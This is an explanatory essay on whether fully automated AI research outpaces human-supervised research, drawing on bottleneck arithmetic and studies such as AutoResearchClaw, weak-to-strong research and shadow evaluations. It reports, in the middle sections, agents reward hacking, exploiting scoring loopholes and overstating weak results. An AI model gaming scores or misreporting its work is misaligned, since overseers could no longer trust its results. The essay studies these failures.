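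Research in biology and robotics is harder to speed up through automation than coding is. A researcher interviewed by Forethought said that progress in robotics depends on real-world data, and that protein folding and the control of fusion reactors also need it to confirm results. If a project requires a two-week laboratory test, two days of human decisions and one day of AI work, the supervised cycle takes 17 days. Removing the human decisions cuts it to about 15 days, which makes the automated cycle only 1.13 times as fast. An automated developer might therefore overtake a supervised rival in coding but stay roughly level with it in drug design.

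Some AI research is also slow to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing new architectures. The easy improvements can run out. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its efficiency. A developer that automates this kind of work may progress quickly at first, then slow to the pace of the parts that AI hasn't sped up.

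### Work that has to happen in sequence

Adding AI researchers can speed up a project only so much when some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models overlook this limit. They include diminishing returns to extra researchers but still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. He gives the counterexample of a robot factory, which couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers worked on it, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

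Trammell adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let people or AI systems divide work, coordinate it and put the results back together. The research effort that counts is whichever is scarcer, the researchers themselves or the capacity to use them at once. Full automation can then lead to three outcomes:

- If that capacity grows at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the standard forecast of an explosion survives.
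- If it grows more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it only keeps up ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

An automated developer would probably start with an advantage here. Automated researchers can begin with identical knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies of the same model have similar blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He doesn't claim the limit will prevent an explosion, and he says hardly anyone has studied its size. Researchers could test it by giving ever larger groups of agents a fixed problem,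 such as training a small language model faster, and seeing when the extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

This limit makes a larger population of agents less valuable, but it doesn't reduce the time lost to human delays. Suppose 20 experiments of 12 hours each must run one after another. They take 10 days, however many chips are available. If a person needs four hours to choose each experiment, the series takes more than 13 days, and the automated developer is 1.33 times as fast.

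### Ways around the limits

The best-known way to save compute is to test ideas on small models and extrapolate. Developers already do this, using regular relationships between a model's size, its training data and its performance. Whitfill and Wu include it in their second model as a factor *x*. If an experiment at a thousandth of frontier size is just as informative as a full-size one, a developer can run 1,000 times as many. But a constant *x* changes neither their estimate of σ nor the conditions for an explosion, because it raises the number of experiments only once. The compute needed for each experiment still grows as frontier models grow. To offset that growth, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

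Some ideas also fail at small scale but work at large scale. One interviewed researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the first, large stage of training improve 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. A developer that ran only small experiments would miss part of that progress.

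A second approach is to keep improving a model after its main training run, through further training or better software around it. Chan and colleagues suggest this as a way to avoid waiting months for each new model, but say it is unclear how far it can go. One researcher interviewed in 2024 said fine-tuning, a common form of further training, used little compute and was limited more by talent, which would make it ideal for plentiful AI labour. But developers publish little about what this stage costs them now.

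Automated AI researchers could also make experiments cheaper by monitoring them constantly, stopping unpromising ones early, and avoiding subtle mistakes, including testing the wrong question. The interviewees disagreed about how much these improvements would save. They expected smaller gains for large experiments, because teams already find most bugs at small scale before a large run.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. This result depends partly on other sectors and on economic growth that pays for more research, so it is weaker evidence about a race between two companies over a year or two.

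A supervised developer can use all of these methods too, since none requires removing people. But they shorten the delays that both pipelines share, so human time takes up more of the supervised cycle. If better methods cut the 30 hours of waiting in the first example to 10, the supervised cycle takes 23 hours and the automated one 13.5, and the automated pipeline's speed advantage rises from a factor of 1.28 to 1.7.

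### How much extra compute could offset

A supervised developer with more chips could make up for its slower decisions by finishing its experiments sooner. In the first example, its cycle takes 43 hours, and 13 of those are human decisions and AI work. To match its rival's 33.5 hours, it has to get the 30 hours of experiments down to 20.5. If extra chips shorten experiments in exact proportion, it needs about 1.5 times as much experiment compute as the automated developer. But if some of the 30 hours consists of steps that have to follow one another, the price rises quickly:

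| Hours that extra chips can't shorten | Experiment compute needed to draw level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 times the rival's |
| 15 | 2.7 times |
| 20 | 20 times |
| 21 or more | no amount is enough |

The supervised developer could instead use the chips to run more experiments in parallel and learn more from each cycle. If what it learns grows with the square root of the number of experiments, it needs 1.65 times as many to make up for a 1.28-fold disadvantage in speed. In the original example, where experiments took no fixed time, extra chips could not have cut the supervised cycle to the automated one's five hours, because the human work alone took 10 hours. Under the same square-root rule, the supervised developer could still have made up for the 2.9-fold disadvantage by running about 8.4 times as many experiments in each cycle.

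AI agents that do research also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. An automated developer that runs many agents has less compute left for experiments, and so does a supervised developer that relies heavily on agents.

Extra compute also takes time to get. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, OpenAI's compute grows by about 2.2 times a year, and each further tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait for new capacity. At that growth rate, reaching 1.5 times the compute takes about six months, and reaching 2.7 times takes about 15 months. A supervised developer that began buying chips only after its rival had automated would fall further behind during those months.

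## Experiments comparing automated research with human-guided research

The calculations so far treat automated and supervised cycles as equally productive. This relies on the second premise in the case for automation, that removing people loses little quality. Experiments can test that premise, but most of them compare AI agents with people, while the competition is between agents working alone and agents guided by people. Two of the studies below vary the amount of guidance.

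### Seven levels of human input

The most direct comparison comes from Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*. Their system takes a research idea through 23 stages, from a literature search to a finished paper. Agents with assigned roles argue about the hypotheses and the results, the system repairs experiments that crash, and a register of logged measurements blocks numbers that no experiment produced. They ran it on ten machine-learning topics at seven levels of human input:

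| Level | Where people step in | Valid papers | Accepted, of valid papers | Accepted, of all ten topics | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 25% | 2 | 4.03 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 37.5% | 3 | 4.28 |
| Post-Experiment | Results, draft, final quality check | 6 | 50% | 3 | 5.08 |
| Gate-Only | Literature, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5.03 |
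| CoPilot | All six points in the Pre- and Post-Experiment rows | 8 | 87.5% | 7 | 7.27 |
| Thorough | The boundaries between phases | 7 | 42.9% | 3 | 4.86 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5.19 |

A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10. The published acceptance rates exclude runs that never produced a valid paper, usually because their experiments yielded no usable results. Over all ten topics, full automation produced two accepted papers, six targeted interventions produced seven, and approval of every step produced five.

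Advice given before the experiment fixed different problems from advice given after it. On one topic, early advice cut a plan from 240 combinations of settings to 60, which the system could finish. Late advice kept the conclusions within what the measurements supported, but it couldn't supply missing measurements. Neither kind alone got more than three papers accepted.

With only ten topics, the acceptance counts are fair evidence that some human help is better than none, but almost no evidence that six interventions are better than 23. If Full-Auto and CoPilot were equally good, a gap as wide as 2 acceptances against 7 would occur about 7% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of papers as independent). If six and 23 interventions worked equally well, a gap as wide as 7 against 5 would occur about two times in three.

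The difference between CoPilot and Step-by-Step is clearer, with CoPilot scoring 2.16 points higher on matched topics. Step-by-Step received the same advice as CoPilot at those six steps, plus an approval at nearly every other step. Liu and colleagues think the extra approvals added noise. But it would be odd if approving routine steps lowered the score by two points, and Step-by-Step also finished all ten papers while CoPilot finished eight.

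The scoring method is another weakness. For the one topic that Liu and colleagues describe in detail, the scores come from the pipeline's own final quality check. That check is also one of the six points where CoPilot receives human input, so that input may have influenced the score as well as the paper. Full-Auto and Pre-Experiment, which get no input there, have the two lowest averages.

Still, the two runs did differ on that topic. The paper was supposed to compare methods of cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will do on new data. In the Full-Auto run, all eight methods gave a result of zero. The system's checker flagged this, but the run continued and produced a paper with no usable comparison. The CoPilot run had instructions to check that the methods gave different results, and its paper did contain a usable comparison.

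The researchers scripted these instructions in advance, so the experiment measures the effect of good, well-timed advice rather than of live supervision. A live supervisor wouldn't always know which fault to warn about, but could react to problems the script didn't anticipate. It is also unclear how much advice the system received, because the paper's table lists 6 interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while its text gives 19 and 29. The larger figures may include extra pauses when the system was unsure and stages that ran more than once.

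A fully automated developer could also retry. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues ran Full-Auto three times on each topic and kept the best result. Full-Auto then produced a paper on all ten topics and the mean score rose to 5.62, but only three papers passed. Retrying recovered some of the lost quality and was cheap, at $3 to $15 a run in model fees.

Human input also mattered less in a larger test on 25 topics, in which two AI judges scored the code, the experiments and the analysis. The system scored 0.648 out of 1 with human advice (CoPilot) and 0.596 without it (Full-Auto). Most of the difference came from the analysis, and very little from writing or running code. A version of the AI Scientist using the same underlying model scored 0.419, so better organization of the agents raised the score more than three times as much as human advice did.

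If each five-hour cycle in the earlier four-week example produces one paper, and these acceptance rates apply, the fully automated pipeline completes 134 cycles and gets about 27 acceptable papers. A pipeline that waits for approval in office hours completes 40 cycles and gets 28. With someone on call day and night, it completes 112 and gets 78. In that example, a quality gain of this size would therefore roughly offset the delay from the slowest supervision and easily outweigh the delay from quick supervision. CoPilot's six interventions would cause more waiting than one approval per cycle, so the true comparison is less favourable to human supervision. However, the automated developer would have to find its 27 good papers among 107 failures.

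The topics were far easier than frontier research. Each experiment had to run in under ten minutes on a single processor core, and most compared textbook methods. Human advice might be more valuable on harder topics, or the advisers might know no better than the agents how to proceed.

### Tasks with a fixed score

Agents have done much better on problems where a program can score the answer. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study for Anthropic, the problem was how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This stands in for people supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

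PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy when trained on correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, a PGR of 0.23 means the student reaches 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it reaches 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked in parallel, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

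The people and the agents worked under different conditions. Assuming eight-hour days, the two people together worked about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They were tuning earlier methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also found agents reward hacking, or scoring well without doing what the task was meant to achieve.

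A better test is whether the methods work elsewhere. The researchers tried two of the agents' ideas, found on data about which chat replies people prefer, on mathematics and coding. The best-scoring idea worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. They then tried one of the leading ideas, with a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, within the noise. The researchers suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the larger model, and that a richer method might have worked. But a developer competing on its best model gains nothing from a discovery until someone gets it to work on that model, and human researchers were still trying to do that here.

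The study also compared more and less human guidance. In one version, each of the nine agents was given a different research direction, such as one kind of method to explore, and in the other the agents chose their own. The directed agents improved faster and ended with a higher score. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. A few sentences of guidance at the start made the later hours more productive, because nine agents achieve much less when they work on the same idea than when they work on different ones.

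More detailed control, in the form of a fixed workflow of planning, coding, testing and analysis, led to worse results than no fixed workflow, because it stopped agents from running a small test before committing to a large one. Wen and colleagues observed this in development runs and did not check it at full scale. It fits the AutoResearchClaw results, in which a few well-placed interventions did best, but two studies with such different designs can't establish a rule.

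In a similar experiment, Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open AI models, asked an agent to find the best mixture of data for training a small model that handles images and text. The model, training code, evaluation and computing budget were all fixed. The agent's best mixture scored 62.8%, compared with 58.8% for the company's own. The agent used 11,000 hours on H100 chips, while the company had used more than 200,000 for its version.

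The difference in compute exaggerates the agent's efficiency, because the human team's hours included comparisons with other datasets and the agent could start from what the team had learned. But the agent also challenged some of the team's earlier conclusions with new experiments and found flaws in the benchmarks. A supervised developer could use an agent in the same way, since a person is needed only at the start and end of the search.

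Agents seem to win these contests mostly by combining known techniques. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 agent solutions to AI research tasks and, after manual review, classed only three (1.2%) as novel. When agents departed from standard techniques, they were more likely to exploit a loophole in the scoring than to find a valid new approach. Combining known techniques can still produce a lot of progress, since a change that makes training cheaper is useful even if its parts are familiar. But a developer that relied on this approach would depend on others to invent new techniques.

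METR (2026) warns that reports of AI contributions to AI research lean towards successes, which makes it hard to generalize from them.

### Open-ended research

Research without a fixed score needs someone to judge it, and conference reviewers are the obvious choice. Reviewers accepted a workshop paper by the AI Scientist, but it was one of three that its developers had submitted. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that reviewing at AI conferences is very noisy. NeurIPS, one of the largest, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that get in.

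Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a strong paper that was still unpublished, then asked the researchers who had written the paper to review the agent's work. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

The experiment used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credits for running experiments on GPUs, and open access to the web. The agents set up the machines, did all the engineering, ran the experiments and wrote the papers without help. The original authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

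AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents proposed directions that impressed the expert reviewers, so weak ideas don't seem to have been the main problem. But the agents dismissed those directions after testing them on small, handmade or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course.

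The agents also had plenty of money left. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. Greater speed would probably not have improved the agents' poor results.

The agents had instructions to get AI reviews of their drafts, and those reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings instead of running better experiments. An AI reviewer therefore can't fully replace a supervisor if the agent doesn't know how to act on the reviews.

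Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one paper with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's own agent software. Nearly all the same failures appeared, which makes it less likely that poor software around the first model caused them. But the study covers only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. No human team attempted the same questions in six days, so the comparison is with work that took people months.

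It also has no human-guided version to compare against. Several of the failures look easy to correct. A supervisor could have told the agent on the second day that its dataset was too small, or that it still had most of its money. We don't know whether a few such remarks would have rescued the papers, as similar ones seem to have done on AutoResearchClaw's easier topics.

Epoch AI tested the discovery of new methods more narrowly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the model has never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents could use any technique that was new to them and brought the same improvement, so they didn't have to rediscover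 SDPO.

The best attempt by recent frontier models achieved 15% of SDPO's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. Owen and Bye call the results underwhelming and warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Epoch AI could choose SDPO only because it had worked, whereas most ideas that human researchers try also fail and are seldom published. A fairer human baseline would be what an average research team achieves with the same budget and no knowledge of SDPO, which might be well below 100% of SDPO's gains. The result does show that current agents can't reliably produce a good new training method on demand, but it doesn't measure how far they are behind an ordinary research team.

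A much larger experiment also found limited originality in agents' research. Over 12 weeks in 2026, agents at 35 human-run laboratories produced 936 studies, mostly about AI. People chose the broad themes and set the budgets, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of recent human preprints. Without human direction, the agents clustered around small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks, much as the undirected agents in the Anthropic study had concentrated on self-training.

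According to the Russian-language report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), two AI judges gave 202 of the agents' papers an average of 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, against 7.00 for comparable human papers. This seems to contradict the experts who found the agents' experiments in the shadow evaluations so poor. One likely reason is that the judges were AI systems. The same project found that AI reviewers that read only the text missed flaws that running the code revealed. AI judges may also like the way AI systems write papers. The experts' verdict on quality is more convincing, though it covers only two papers.

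### Why a score makes such a difference

A reliable score lets an agent make up for poor judgement by trying more ideas. Suppose 1% of an agent's ideas work, compared with 10% of an experienced researcher's. By the formula used earlier for random audits, the researcher has a 65% chance of at least one success in 10 independent attempts, and the agent has a 63% chance in 100. If the agent can easily make ten times as many attempts, the researcher's better judgement provides very little advantage.

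Without such a score, someone has to judge which ideas worked, and will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the judge approves 90% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. Then 67% of the researcher's approved ideas are good, but only 15% of the agent's are. If the agent makes more attempts, its list of approved ideas grows, but still only 15% of them are good, and later experiments build on that list.

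This explains most of the difference between the two groups of studies. An agent searching for a data mixture can tell from the score whether it has improved, but one deciding what would settle an open question has to recognize a bad dataset itself.

InnovationEval doesn't fit the explanation neatly, because its agents were also trying to improve something measurable. The number of attempts an agent can make probably matters too. In the weak-to-strong study, each training run took less than two hours on small models, and Karpathy's experiments were even shorter. A new training method may take far longer to test properly, and it may differ too much from existing techniques for an agent to find it through a long series of small changes.

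OpenAI's figures for its own research don't fit a simple pattern either. Agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models, even though the speed and correctness of such code are fairly easy to measure. The code also has to work with the software and hardware around it, and a single score may not show whether it does. Wen and colleagues expect the same difficulty when they use their agents on production systems.

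In the weak-to-strong study and the Hugging Face experiment, people had also chosen the problem and defined the score before the agents began. A fully automated developer would have to do both itself. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in this kind of research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without cheating or overfitting. Designing an evaluation is open-ended work because developers can't use a simpler score to check that it measures the right thing. A supervised developer can keep an advantage if agents remain poor at this work, because its people can decide what to search for and leave nearly all the searching to agents. If agents become good at it, they will be able to solve many problems that now need a human judge, by making large numbers of attempts.

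### Two whole programmes with equal compute

These studies produce a paper, a score or a data mixture, but a developer's progress depends on thousands of such results and on how well they work together. No study has yet compared two whole development programmes, one with people and one without, using the same compute over several generations of models.

Only a comparison of that length could show whether the two sides' advantages grow. A poor choice of direction may do little damage in five days but waste months of a large programme. A gain in speed that looks trivial in a single project might also matter a great deal once each model helps to build the next. The shorter studies can't show which effect is larger, and they leave out most of the time that supervision takes. In AutoResearchClaw, the human advice was ready before the runs began, so waiting for a person never delayed the human-guided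 papers.

A small version of this experiment seems affordable. Ten teams of agents could work on a series of linked problems without help, while ten others received a few hours of advice each week from live researchers, with the waiting time counted. The two groups would have equal budgets, and each would have to build on its own earlier results, including the wrong ones. At the weak-to-strong study's prices, a five-day round would cost about $360,000, plus the researchers' pay. Outside experts would then judge the results on problems that neither group had seen. This would measure how quickly errors and good choices accumulate, but the agents would still run on models that someone else had built. To find out what happens when each programme trains its own successors, a frontier developer would have to divide its chips between the two for many months.

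## Whether human judgement keeps its value as AI improves

Even a conclusive experiment of that kind would apply only to the models it used. AI systems improve within months and people don't, so human advice that helps an agent this year might hold it back next year.

### The argument for collaboration

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, expect collaboration to win. Writing from FAIR, a research laboratory at Meta, they want developers to build AI that does research with people, which they call co-improvement, instead of AI that improves itself. They think this is both the faster and the safer way to reach superintelligence, or AI that far surpasses people. Their case for speed has three premises:

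1. People and AI systems are good at different things, so a team can do better research than either could alone.
2. AI still needs some paradigm shifts that nobody has found, and people working with AI will find them sooner than AI would by itself.
3. Collaborating on research is a skill that developers can measure and train, as they have done with coding.

The paper argues that collaboration is safer because people who take part in every step have more chances to correct a bad direction. That could be true even if collaboration were slower, in which case a developer would have to choose between speed and safety. The paper doesn't test its position with an experiment.

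The first premise may soon stop being true. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, and successful co-improvement to end in a system that can improve itself. A supervised developer's prospects depend on how long people will still have something to add, but Weston and Foerster don't estimate this.

Supporters of the second premise cite past advances such as training on human feedback and the pairing of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, with a new kind of image-recognition network. People found these after many dead ends, but no AI capable of research existed at the time, so the examples don't show that AI couldn't have found them. Anthropic adds that paradigm shifts arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. A developer that automated only this incremental work could gain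 on its rivals for years before it missed the next big idea. Writers who follow I. J. Good in this debate often picture a race lasting a year or two, and Anthropic's point seems stronger over that period. Over a decade, missing a paradigm shift could set a developer back by more than all the time it had saved.

Even if the third premise is true, it may not help the supervised developer. Training an AI system to collaborate requires human feedback, which is slow and expensive to collect, while an agent that works alone can practise continuously against automatic scores. The skills on Weston and Foerster's list include finding problems, building benchmarks, designing experiments and analysing errors. A fully automated pipeline needs all of these too, so a developer that successfully trained its AI in them would make its own researchers easier to replace.

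Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 437* that co-improvement is a sensible goal but may be hard to achieve. He wonders whether the two researchers are anxious about automated research and "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist", and answers only "Perhaps". A guess about their motives doesn't refute any of the premises, but he is right that competing developers won't necessarily adopt a better way of doing research.

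### When a person improves on the AI alone

A person improves on an AI system's decisions only if the person is right in some cases where the AI is wrong and if the pair can recognize enough of those cases to know whose answer to use.

Suppose an AI system decides whether to pursue or drop each of 100 ideas, and gets 80 right. A human reviewer would get 70 right, and the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The two disagree on 38 ideas. The AI is right on 24 of these and the reviewer on 14. If the reviewer overrides the AI whenever they disagree, the pair gets 70 right, ten fewer than the AI alone.

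Now suppose the reviewer overrides the AI only ten times, when they feel sure, and is right in seven of those cases. The pair gets 84 right. A less accurate reviewer can therefore still help, but it gets harder as the AI improves:

| Decisions the AI gets right | Disagreements | Reviewer right in these | Pair's result if the reviewer always overrides | Pair's result with perfect deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
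| 60 | 46 | 28 (61%) | 70 | 88 |
| 80 | 38 | 14 (37%) | 70 | 94 |
| 90 | 34 | 7 (21%) | 70 | 97 |

A reviewer can trust their own opinion over that of the weakest AI system, but when they disagree with the strongest, they are wrong about four times out of five and have to work out which disagreements they are right about.

Shared mistakes make this impossible. If the reviewer in the middle row were wrong about all 20 ideas that the AI got wrong, plus ten others, they would disagree with the AI only about those ten and would be wrong every time. This could easily happen to a reviewer who reads only the AI's summary of its results. A reviewer who knows something the AI doesn't, such as why a similar project failed last year, is less likely to share its mistakes.

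The value of human review also depends on how much time each kind of mistake wastes. If stopping a bad training run saves ten days and stopping a good one wastes two, a reviewer who stops runs saves time overall by being right only slightly more than one time in six. People may therefore be worth keeping as a check on a few high-stakes decisions long after they have become worse than the AI at ordinary ones.

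The review also takes time. Getting 84 decisions right instead of 80 is a gain of 5%, but in the earlier four-week example, having someone on call to approve every cycle reduced the number of cycles by 16%. Waiting for that reviewer is worthwhile only if each wrong decision does a lot of damage.

### What studies of human-AI teams have found

Most human-AI teams in experiments seem to fail to defer to whichever partner is better. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. Teams did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would outscore about 70% of people working without AI. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

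The same three researchers had found this pattern in 2024, in a meta-analysis of 370 results that mostly involved older, non-generative AI. Human-AI teams outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but scored 0.23 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on one generation of AI.

This comparison is harder on the teams than a comparison of a supervised developer with an automated one would be. An automated developer has only the AI, but these teams had to beat the person whenever the person outperformed the AI. Picking the better solo performer after seeing the scores also slightly favours the solo side, because luck partly determines which one scores higher. The teams' average disadvantage against AI alone must therefore be smaller than 0.35, and they could even have an advantage.

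Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and the findings varied widely between experiments. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed the outliers, the shortfall shrank to 0.20. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction for the newer analysis, with only small human audits.

Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The experiments differed in other ways, so this division of labour may not be the cause, but it is a plausible one. If a person chooses the direction and an agent does the searching, they have fewer occasions to overrule each other. The results are therefore stronger evidence against having a supervisor second-guess every experiment than against having one set the question and leave the agent to work on it. The second arrangement also did well in the guided agent experiments described earlier.

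### The example of chess

In chess, people remained useful partners to computers for years after Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2005, two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were weaker players but skilled at comparing the programs' suggestions and deciding which to trust.

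This advantage faded during the 2010s as chess programs improved, though no single match marks its end. Today, a person who overrules a leading program in an ordinary game will nearly always make a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, top games usually end in draws, so a skilled human partner can make little difference. Human judgement in chess thus kept some value for more than a decade after a machine beat the best human player, but it has since lost most of that value.

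Human judgement should keep its value for longer in research than it did in chess. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from each one. Research has no fixed set of possible steps, its results can be slow and ambiguous, and a researcher can decide that the original question was the wrong one. But human judgement may lose its value sooner in the parts of AI research where results can be scored quickly and reliably. AI is also improving faster than chess programs did after 1997, so the same stages might take much less than a decade.

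### Whether AI is acquiring research taste

People who expect human judgement to keep its value usually point to research taste. Anthropic tested part of this using real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It found 129 moments where a researcher had taken a detour, showed different Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the AI's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%.

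The improvement is probably real, since it is about twice the standard error even when calculated as if each model had faced different moments. But 64% doesn't mean that Claude had better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments where people had gone wrong. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If all moments were of these two kinds, people would have to go wrong in more than 68% of them for the AI to be better on average. Nobody carried out the AI's suggestions, so the judge had to guess their results.

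These results suggest that people and AI could help each other, since the AI often had a better idea just when a researcher was about to lose time. But to benefit, the researcher would have to recognize those moments before knowing how the session would end.

A newer test compares results instead of opinions. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave AI models and 24 human experts eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data. The person or model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 chip. The measure is how much computing each side needs to reach the same score:

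compute multiplier = expert's chip hours / model's chip hours

If the best expert took 40 hours to reach a score and a model matched it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) compared with the best of at least two experts on each task. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months. Both trends can hold if progress on a task slows towards the end, because a slightly better researcher then reaches the expert's final score much earlier without getting much beyond it. A supervised developer should therefore worry more about how fast AI designs experiments than about the quality of its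 final results.

The tasks measured only part of research taste, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and gave both sides a clear score to aim for. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts Opus was compared against had still seen the scores. But we would expect a drop if AI relies on a score to make up for weaker judgement.

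Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 AI submissions and found no invented components, meaning ones that didn't exist in the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so this isn't evidence that the human contribution is irreplaceable. Forty chip hours may be too little compute for invention.

One clear advantage of the experts was that the best of them measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check for this variation. A person who added this habit to the AI's faster search might do better than either alone, but the study didn't test this because the experts weren't allowed AI help with designing or interpreting experiments.

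AI looks much worse at coming up with projects. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only papers published by the end of 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Even the human papers had little in common with one another, so the study used the overlap between them as its baseline. The overlap in ideas between the AI proposals and the human papers was only 18% of that baseline. The models often found the problems that researchers went on to study, but seldom the specific methods they used.

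Agreement with other researchers is an imperfect measure of taste because a proposal that nobody else made could be a neglected opportunity, though experts in a blinded review rated the proposals that matched no human paper lowest. A bigger weakness is that at least four of the six models were small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and size seems to matter for this skill. *rTaste* (2026) asked models to propose five cheap experiments, forecast the results and rank them before running any. About three in five proposals from the four larger models met that paper's standard, compared with about one in five from two smaller ones. Having a team of agents make the proposals didn't measurably improve them.

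Forecasting experiment results is very useful to a developer that is short of chips. If one of ten one-day experiments will work and the developer tries them in random order, finding it takes 5.5 days on average. If a forecast always places that experiment among the top five, finding it takes three days on average. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well AI models forecast the results of 1,173 experiments. The best models' errors were about halfway between those of a naive rule that repeats the last score and the minimum that random variation allows. On the current trend, models won't close 90% of that gap until late 2030, much later than one might expect from the rapid growth in the compute multiplier.

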